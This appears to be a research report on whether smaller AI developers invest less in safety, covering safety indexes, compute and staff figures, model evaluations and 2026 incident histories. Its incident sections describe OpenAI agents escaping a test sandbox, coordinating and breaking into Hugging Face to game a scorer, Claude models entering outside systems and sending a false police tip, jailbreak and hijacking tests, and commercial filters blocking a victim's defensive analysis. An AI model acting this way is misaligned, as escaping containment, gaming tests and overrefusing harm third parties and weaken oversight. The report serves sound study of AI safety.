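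Neither company's size changed in a way that could explain this. Meta was already very large in December, and xAI gained a richer parent when SpaceX took it over. But both companies changed their conduct. Meta ran more tests, both internally and with outsiders, and published a more detailed safety framework. The reviewers also noticed a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after Meta reshuffled its leadership. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and the reviewers also counted the scandal over Grok's images against it.

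Some of the changes in rank may come from revisions to the index. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on companies' responses to serious incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. The changes in rank also don't rule out an effect of company size, because a company's resources could set a rough range for its rating while its managers determine where in that range it falls.

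Despite their funding, the four top-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. Outside testers finished their safety tests of an OpenAI model only after the company had put it into broad internal use.

### Do other ratings agree?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks for SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. They used 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, where 100% would mean meeting every criterion perfectly.

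Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) came first here too, and the pattern by size looks similar. The three large AI startups average 28%, compared with 17% for the six established technology companies (Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the South Korean firm Naver). Magic and Cohere, two smaller startups, got 11% and 8%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of all six established companies, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

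The averages leave out companies without a published framework. Stelling and colleagues name six developers that promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but hadn't published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Five of the six are startups. Counting a missing framework as zero would make the smaller developers look considerably worse than the scores for Magic and Cohere do.

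However, SaferAI scored what companies promise in their frameworks without considering whether they keep those promises. xAI's 16% is close to the median, although it released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. A careful company that writes little down would score badly. The focus on written promises also explains why Meta (21%) ranks just above Google DeepMind (20%) in SaferAI's ranking but below it in the AI Safety Index. Meta makes more detailed commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind has a stronger record of research and testing. SaferAI deliberately left that record out, partly because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones.

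The two ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a third rating, does not follow this pattern. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and business. IBM scored 95, while the average was 41. xAI and Midjourney, a small maker of image generators, tied for last at 14. But AI21 Labs, a small Israeli startup, came first among the six companies scored in all three editions of the index. Meta and OpenAI, which had led that group in 2023, came fifth and sixth.

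A developer's transparency seems to depend more on its kind of customer than on its size. The four developers that sell only to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest, and got about five times as many points on average for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the small startups AI21 Labs and Writer prepared their own transparency reports, whereas the researchers had to compile Anthropic's. So even a small company can apparently disclose a lot when it has a commercial reason to.

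All three ratings place xAI in the lower half, and Anthropic does well in each. They differ on Meta and on whether small companies do badly, partly because they measure different things. For example, a developer can be very open about a model that it hardly tested for dangerous capabilities.

### What else the grades pick up

Alibaba is much larger than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Both are Chinese, and neither has published a safety framework. Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch and lets regulators fine companies up to 5% of turnover, so a Chinese developer may do safety work for its regulator that reviewers used to American practices never see. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese rules to reduce this problem. But reviewers still had to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law, and they attributed Z.ai's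 rating largely to the regulations it operates under. Two of the three smallest companies are in China, so nine grades are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of country.

Company size is also hard to separate from openness, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all release open-weight models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the index penalises open-source work, since business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from training away a model's safeguards, which hardly any open-weight developer could satisfy. But an open-weight developer can publish a whistleblower policy or a safety framework as easily as anyone else, and Mistral had published neither. Some of the penalty may also reflect a real danger, because customers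 can remove safety controls from open-weight models.

Beliefs about risk affect the grades directly. The reviewers say Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, while Anthropic says it began as a safety research lab. Axios notes that several panel members are known for worrying about advanced AI, and a company that considers such worries exaggerated will do badly on existential safety. Dropping that domain would barely change the order, though, because the bottom six companies all got an F in it.

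The effect of disclosure on the ratings is harder to discount. The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places in the ranking, ahead of the four that didn't. Companies with good practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about them. Test reports, policies and survey answers all take staff time, which is a greater burden for a company with a few hundred people. Small companies may therefore score lower partly because they document and disclose less.

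### Who is missing

None of the nine companies is truly small. The institute chose them mainly for having highly capable models, now or in the past, and for continuing to invest in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. A ten-person firm that modifies another company's model for use in clinics would not be included, and even Moonshot is absent.

Choosing companies by capability can also create a misleading link between size and neglect. Suppose a small developer can reach the frontier only by putting nearly all its staff on capabilities, while a large one can reach it and still staff a safety department. Small companies that divided their effort more evenly would be left out of the index. The index would then show small developers neglecting safety even if most small developers, including all those with weaker models, took adequate care. It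 would still be informative about small companies at the frontier, the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk.

Even for those companies, nobody can convert the grades into safety effort per unit of risk. Meta's score is four times Mistral's, but that doesn't mean Meta does four times as much for safety, so dividing the scores by users or capability would produce a meaningless number. When the institute picked its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard the institute used, while Anthropic's Mythos had already found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. If DeepSeek's models were much less dangerous than Anthropic's, its F might represent more care per unit of risk than Anthropic's C+. But DeepSeek releases its models' weights openly, and if the risk from that outweighed the difference in capability, the F might represent far less.

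## Budgets, staff and research output at AI companies

Budgets and headcounts would measure safety effort more directly than grades that depend on what a company discloses, but few companies publish them, and those that do are mostly large. The best public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing during one week of July 2026. No small developer seems to have published a comparable figure, so nobody can yet check directly whether small developers put less into safety than large ones.

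### What company accounts show

American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development spending, but not how much of it went to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company sells shares to the public, describes Anthropic's legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending.

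Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion, reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), is a poor guide to its spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so its safety work isn't limited by a shortage of money.

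The filing has more detail on computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users, and includes safety research. Gan's use of a separate Anthropic post for the safety share suggests that the filing has no better information on it.

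Outside estimates don't separate safety from other work either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing five developers, all among the largest, use for research and development and how much for running their models.

Companies also describe themselves differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that investors will see a normal company. In its public posts, Anthropic has an incentive to play up that willingness.

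### Six percent of research computing

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed that AI companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate their computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most inputs. Outsiders have not yet verified it, but Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check the numbers from inside the company.

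EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of research and development computing from July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

Converting this to dollars takes some guesswork. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that research took 60% of such spending in 2025. If that share held and the July week was typical, safety computing cost about $360 million in the quarter, or roughly 2% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the same period. Even if research had used all of the computing, the figure would be only about $600 million.

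If Moonshot also spent 2% of its $300 million in revenue on safety computing, it would spend about $6 million a year, compared with about $1.4 billion at Anthropic. The two companies' models are about equally capable, so Moonshot would spend less than a hundredth as much per unit of risk, at least for harms that depend mainly on capability.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't represent everything the company puts into safety. A researcher's salary for a week spent reading transcripts, for example, is a safety expense that involves almost no computing.

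IT之家 also describes two systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One checks actions before the agents carry them out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. The other reviews finished work, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. For a small developer, building a system that picks the right 50 transcripts would be much harder than finding someone to read them, and most of the cost of building it is fixed.

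### Promised and assumed shares

Other figures quoted for safety computing are promises, recommendations or assumptions. In 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team behind the pledge less than a year later.

The pledge also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's total merely doubled every year, the promised amount would shrink to 5% of it after two years and 1.25% after four. In 2024, a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

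Gan's model assumes that a lab gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. That 5% is a share of all computing, whereas the 6% Anthropic reported is a share of research computing. Safety gets 5 of every 55 units of research computing in the model, or about 9%. If research takes 60% of Anthropic's computing, its 6% would be about 3.6% of the total. The model therefore assumes a larger share for safety than Anthropic reported.

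More computing also buys less than proportional progress in this model. If *s* is the share of computing that goes to safety, the lab accumulates safety knowledge at a speed proportional to

½ + ½ · √(*s* / 5%).

The first half stands for what a lab learns without dedicated computing, for example by studying the models it already has in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by 21%, and cutting it to zero halves the speed. Gan chose these numbers for illustration. If they are roughly right, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's safety share would learn more than a tenth as fast.

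The formula uses the share of computing that a developer gives to safety, not the amount, which is convenient for following one lab over time but doubtful for comparing labs. It implies that a developer with 1,000 chips would learn as fast as one with a million if both gave safety the same share. Some safety experiments need a large model and many chips, so the smaller developer would probably learn more slowly unless it could rely on what others publish.

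### Safety staff

Figures on staff are patchier than those on computing, and come mostly from press reports and survey answers. Reported figures include two or three people on xAI's team for preventing major harms, dozens at OpenAI and ten or more at Z.ai.

Dozens of safety staff would be at most about 2% of the 4,500 people OpenAI employed before its expansion in 2026. Ten would be about 3% of the staff at a company of Moonshot's size. A small developer can therefore have a higher share of safety staff than a large one and still have too few people to cover hacking, biology, child safety and emergencies at once.

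Job titles make the shares even less reliable, because a company could raise its share by renaming its content moderators "safety staff" without improving safety.

### Safety as a share of publications

Research output is easier to count than staff. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind in January 2026. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else, then classified each publication as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

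The study plots each company's safety share over time instead of giving a single percentage. OpenAI's share was rising. Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, though many of its papers were about applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which surprised Finke, who concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts concerned safety, the margin of error on that share would be about 20 percentage points either way (at 90% confidence). For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, the margin would be 34 points. Fitting a curve across years narrows these margins, but Finke notes that the companies' ranges still overlap or nearly overlap.

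Finke considers the study's measurements accurate but has larger doubts about whether they bear on the real question. The study counts a short announcement the same as a year of work. It also compares blog posts from two companies with a paper index from the third, and companies set different standards for what deserves a post. Anthropic's decline might only mean that its product teams had started writing more.

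Readers of a cross-posted copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found further problems. The study missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment blog, so it probably undercounted Anthropic's safety work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers safety's share of its publications but isn't evidence about its chatbots. Commenters also said that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety's share of publications overstates its share of research, especially at the most secretive companies.

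None of this tests the effect of company size, because all three companies are large. Finke left out Mistral, DeepSeek and others partly because they don't collect their research as tidily.

### Why safety spending is hard to separate

In its filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool". The same chips can train a product and later test it for dangerous abilities. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, can also serve both product and safety purposes.

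A project's safety label is not enough to show how it will affect risk, and this matters for policy. Gan considers a regulator who must fix how a lab divides its computing before anyone knows how safety research works. In ten scenarios where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the regulator's best fixed rule brings catastrophe risk within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed choice would achieve. Where safety work does advance capabilities, the gap can be 5.9 points (assuming customers can use all the computing that finished research frees up).

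Better records would help, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job, including its chip-hours, who ran it and which model it involved. Auditors could then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Companies would have reasons to cheat, but Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

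That would be accurate enough for their purpose of verifying large shifts, such as a cut in capability research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. But the error could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported, which is too large for measuring safety.

Totals for the whole industry's safety spending deserve even more suspicion. Precise dollar amounts circulate widely but usually can't be traced to company accounts. A credible total would come with a list of the companies covered, a definition of safety spending and a source for each company's figure. Applying Anthropic's 6% to other companies' research budgets would not give a reliable total, because xAI and Anthropic evidently differ too much.

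### Surveys of businesses that use AI

Surveys cover many more companies, but mostly ones that use AI instead of developing it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), includes a survey of business leaders run with the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey was about "responsible AI", which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. Respondents named gaps in knowledge (59%) as an obstacle more often than limited budgets (48%) or uncertainty about regulation (41%). The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

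Incident response seems to have become harder. In both years, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, but the share of these that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share of organisations that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. They may have become worse at responding, or experience may have made them rate themselves more honestly.

These percentages pool companies of all sizes, so they can't show whether budgets constrain small firms more. The survey also excludes China, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are based. The results suggest that money may not be the main obstacle for developers, since a firm that doesn't know how to test a model won't solve that problem by setting aside funds.

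### What a minimal programme costs

The rough cost of basic safety work shows how much of the problem money could explain. Suppose a developer runs one dangerous-capability evaluation a year, hires outsiders for one red-teaming exercise and employs one person to handle incidents.

Published figures cover only a small part of the cost. The computing for ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack costs at most about $850. Checking once that the test works takes a human expert 20 hours, which would add about $3,000 at $150 an hour. The staff time in the table is an assumption, valued at the same rate, or $300,000 a year for each specialist.

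| Item | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Two specialists for three months | $150,000 |
| Outside red-teaming exercise | Four specialists for a month, plus 50% for their firm's overhead and profit | $150,000 |
| Incident-response post | One full-time employee | $300,000 |
| Total | Equivalent of two full-time employees | $600,000 |

If other employees cost the same on average, the programme takes 4% of the staff budget at a 50-person developer and 0.04% at a 5,000-person developer. If both developers spend as much on computing as on staff, the programme takes 2% and 0.02% of their total budgets, respectively. The assumed salary hardly affects these percentages, because higher pay would raise the programme's cost and the rest of the staff budget together.

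The gap narrows if the large developer releases more models. If it ran ten evaluations a year instead of one, its programme would need the equivalent of 6.5 employees, or 0.13% of its staff. The small developer would still need about 30 times as large a share of its staff.

One incident responder also can't provide round-the-clock cover, which takes at least four full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. That would raise the small developer's programme to six employees, or 12% of its staff. In practice, it would probably ask its engineers to take turns on call, which is cheaper but depends on people who have other jobs. Legal compliance would add further costs.

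A 50-person company would have to give up two hires to run the basic programme, and might well skip it if it had little revenue. At Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, the same programme would take less than 1% of staff and 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that can afford to train a model near the frontier can afford this much safety work, though $600,000 would pay for far less than the research and monitoring that Anthropic describes.

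## Tests of released models and records of incidents

Safety spending is useful only if it makes models harder to misuse, or makes harmful events rarer and shorter. Smaller developers' models mostly do worse on tests of misuse. But most of the small developers in these tests are Chinese companies that release their models' weights, so the results don't separate the effect of size from the effects of country and open weights. In the incident records, however, some of the largest companies were responsible for the best-documented failures of 2026. Those failures are well documented partly because the companies searched for them and published what they found.

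### A small developer's model under test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese open-weight models with leading American ones. The most detailed recent comparison is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a thousandth of the combined annualized revenue OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026. But its shares were worth $65 billion in July, so it could presumably raise money for safety work.

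CAISI first measured how dangerous the model's hacking abilities could be. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult security puzzles.

| Hacking test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (share of attack milestones reached) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
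| CTF-Archive (share of puzzles solved) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

To test the safeguards, CAISI then sent each model 30 openly malicious requests, both as written and with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building an attack step by step and had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

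Another test covered hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

Z.ai published coding results when it released the model, but CAISI lists no results from the company on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. This is consistent with the failing grade the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai for risk assessment.

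A less capable model needs less protection, so weaker safeguards could still be proportionate to the risk. Claude Opus 4.6 is the fairest comparison with GLM-5.2, because CAISI found their hacking abilities similar and included Opus 4.6 in the safeguard tests. The American models refused far more of the biology questions, so at least in biology, the gap in safeguards is probably larger than any gap in capability could justify.

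How capable Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears depends heavily on the test. It comes close to the best American models on a general index, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models. The earlier rough estimate, that Moonshot spends less than a hundredth as much as Anthropic on safety computing per unit of risk, assumed that the two companies' models were equally capable. K3's weaker hacking ability narrows that gap but probably doesn't close it.

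### Size, country and open weights

In CAISI's comparison, as in the AI Safety Index, developer size is hard to separate from country and openness. The small developers are all Chinese and release their models' weights, while the large ones are American and do not release theirs.

Open release directly explains some of the gap. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra protections, such as classifiers that screen requests for dangerous topics. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, with only the refusals built in by training. Z.ai may run filters on its own service that this test would miss. The comparison is therefore a better guide to risk than to how much safety work Z.ai has done, since an attacker can choose the downloaded copy. It may understate the risk, because someone with a copy can remove the refusals.

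Differences among the Chinese developers are more informative about effort. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models in the same tests. All three companies are Chinese, release their weights and have far less revenue than the American leaders, so something else must explain why Z.ai did better. Its managers may have cared more about safety, or its engineers may have found better methods.

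Small developers may also be improving. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A year later, GLM-5.2 refused most such requests. The two tests used different requests, so the results only suggest an improvement.

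A company's size is also easy to confuse with the size or ability of its model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, presented results from a contest in which people tried to break many models. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, and the speaker attributed most of the progress to effort and investment. If that's right, a small developer can't rely on more capable models to bring better safeguards and has to put effort and money into them.

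To separate the explanations, testers would need to compare large Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba, with large American ones and small Western developers of closed models, all under the same conditions. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has come closest. It publishes safety grades for named systems using its main benchmark, AILuminate. In the first results, from December 2024, small open-weight models from Google and Microsoft earned "Very Good", a better grade than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. So small open-weight models can get good grades, at least with ordinary prompts. The only "Poor" went to OLMo, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built mainly for research. One result for one small organisation is very weak evidence, and all these models are now obsolete.

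A later MLCommons test is less useful for comparing companies because MLCommons removed the developers' names from the draft release, so outsiders can't sort the results by company size. The test gives a model 1,200 ordinary prompts from twelve risk categories, then repeats the exercise with jailbreaks and measures how much the safety grade drops. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned the top grade of "Excellent" and three earned "Very Good". The draft covers only English and single exchanges.

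FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Comparing that cost with each developer's safety budget could show what the budget bought, but four models are too few to separate the effect of company size from other factors.

### Why incident counts mislead

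Two public databases record AI incidents. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a news article. Its editors group the reports by event and record who allegedly built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find news stories for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which separates events that caused harm from those that could have.

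Neither database records how many people used each system, so their counts can't show which company is more careful. If they listed 40 incidents for Firm A, the invented firm from earlier with 200 million users, and one for Firm B, with 1 million users, Firm A would have 40 times as many incidents but only a fifth as many per user. Even the per-user comparison would be very uncertain. With only one incident recorded, Firm B's true rate could be anywhere between about 0.03 and 5.6 per million users (at 95% confidence), a range that easily includes Firm A's rate of 0.2.

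Uneven press coverage makes the problem worse. If reporters hear of half of Firm A's incidents and a tenth of Firm B's, then Firm A had 80 incidents and Firm B had 10, and Firm B's rate per user is 25 times Firm A's. Nobody knows the reporting rates, but the databases probably miss a larger share of incidents at small companies, because a large company has more users who might complain, more reporters covering it and more staff who might talk.

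The databases also count each event as one incident regardless of its size, so a false tip that landed in a spam folder could count the same as three million sexualised images.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike the counts, case histories can show how long a company took to notice a problem, tell people about it and fix it. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a much smaller company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

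METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had improvised in a software store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they were looking for a way to trick the scorer. Early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had said that the agents wanted answers to the test.

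OpenAI's own technical report shows how many chances the company had to stop this earlier:

- By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the software store. Around then an internal team noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
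- On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.
- On July 19, another alarm went off. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

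OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Detection took eight days from the start of the break-in. The company stopped the tests for good 54 days after the first known escape in May, even though some of its staff had noticed the warning signs along the way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs.

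Lack of money can't have been the obstacle, since OpenAI had a monitoring tool, on-call responders and a written plan for safety incidents. It also had an automatic reviewer, which it used in its products but not in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on transcripts of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The staff who saw the message board apparently didn't get the news to the people in charge of incidents, who still didn't grasp its significance in early July. OpenAI is now writing rules on which model behaviours require escalation and who may halt a test. Z.ai says it has a named incident commander and holds live drills, but OpenAI's experience suggests that such a plan may fail in a kind of incident nobody planned for.

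Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, three days before the alarm at OpenAI, reports that Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion and that the company had closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. A victim has an advantage in detection because the damage is on its own machines, but the case shows that a smaller company can respond quickly. The company's alerting also had a gap. The attack peaked over a weekend, with 7,677 of roughly 17,600 recorded actions on Saturday, July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

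Safeguards at the large developers slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. GLM-5.2's permissiveness, which lowers its score in a safeguard test, helped a victim in this case.

METR's work supports only part of this history. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details, and OpenAI's response to the incident was outside their scope. The account of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to soften it, although the account is unflattering. METR also used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, two-thirds of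 the $600,000 estimated above for a year of a minimal safety programme, so a small developer might struggle to support a similar investigation.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. The company checked 141,006 runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some runs, and these contained a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January.

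Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents as severe. All four incidents had happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's misconfigured environment gave Claude internet access, although Claude had been told it had none.

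Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, besides searching, Anthropic moved teams onto security work, and that the teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual jobs.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude getting around a paywall or submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on July 18 a small Claude model used one such form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after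 the submission.

The incident did little harm, but the delay before the police heard about it is worrying. Anthropic was already looking for unauthorised actions on the internet by July 30, but the police didn't hear about this one until ten weeks later. Anthropic's first search had covered only hacking tests, and this incident happened during an ordinary web task.

### Character.AI and xAI

Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, is the small company among the four cases. It had roughly a hundred employees after Google hired its founders in 2024, but about 20 million monthly users. In February 2024 a 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had failed to protect minors. Character.AI announced new safety measures the same month, including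 a notice that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline. In November 2025 it stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with the family, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

xAI needed almost no time to detect the problem in the scandal over Grok's images, because the images were public and X's safety staff had warned of the danger beforehand. The company introduced its first limits on January 9 and announced broader ones on January 14, but neither stopped the images completely.

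| Company and event | Harm began | Company detected it | Company disclosed or acknowledged it | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 19 (8 days) | July 21 (10 days) | Blocked the test July 20; stopped work on the main model July 25 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 18, 2026 | By October 7 (at most 81 days) | Told police October 7; published October 9 | Began changing Claude's training |
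| Character.AI: death of a teenage user | February 2024 | By October 2024 | October 2024 (8 months) | Ended open-ended chat for minors November 2025 (21 months) |
| xAI: sexualised images | December 2025 | Staff warned before release | Early January 2026 | Partial limits from January 9 |

The small company took longest to correct its problem, but the cases don't show a consistent pattern by size. xAI had billions in revenue and advance warning, and still released the feature. It would also be unfair to compare the two delays directly, because an intrusion sets off alarms on a server, whereas a company may learn of a user's distress only when a family gets in touch.

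How a company responds to a safety problem may depend more on what it would lose by fixing it than on the company's size. OpenAI had little to lose by stopping an internal test, and it did so within hours of the July 19 alarm. Character.AI lost part of its audience when it barred minors from open-ended chats, and xAI would have lost some growth if it had strictly limited Grok's images. Both companies delayed or held back. Four well-known cases can't establish this as a rule, and a small company that depends on one product may find such losses harder to accept than a large company would.

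### Failures that nobody records

Developers find more incidents when they search harder, as Anthropic's record shows. Anthropic would have reported three break-ins if it had stopped after its first search, and none if it hadn't kept the transcripts. A developer that keeps few logs and never searches them will have fewer known incidents than Anthropic, regardless of how its models behave.

Large developers create some dangers that small ones can't. OpenAI's test involved tens of thousands of agents, which a company short of chips could hardly run. A fair comparison would divide incidents by the number of agent runs as well as by the number of users, but companies publish too little about either to make this possible.

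Open-weight developers may have the most unrecorded incidents. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it didn't know which model was behind it. It learned that OpenAI's agents were involved only because OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind and got in touch. If the attacker had been running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, Z.ai or Moonshot would have had no logs to search, and the incident might never have been attributed to either company.

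## Surveys and accident statistics from other industries

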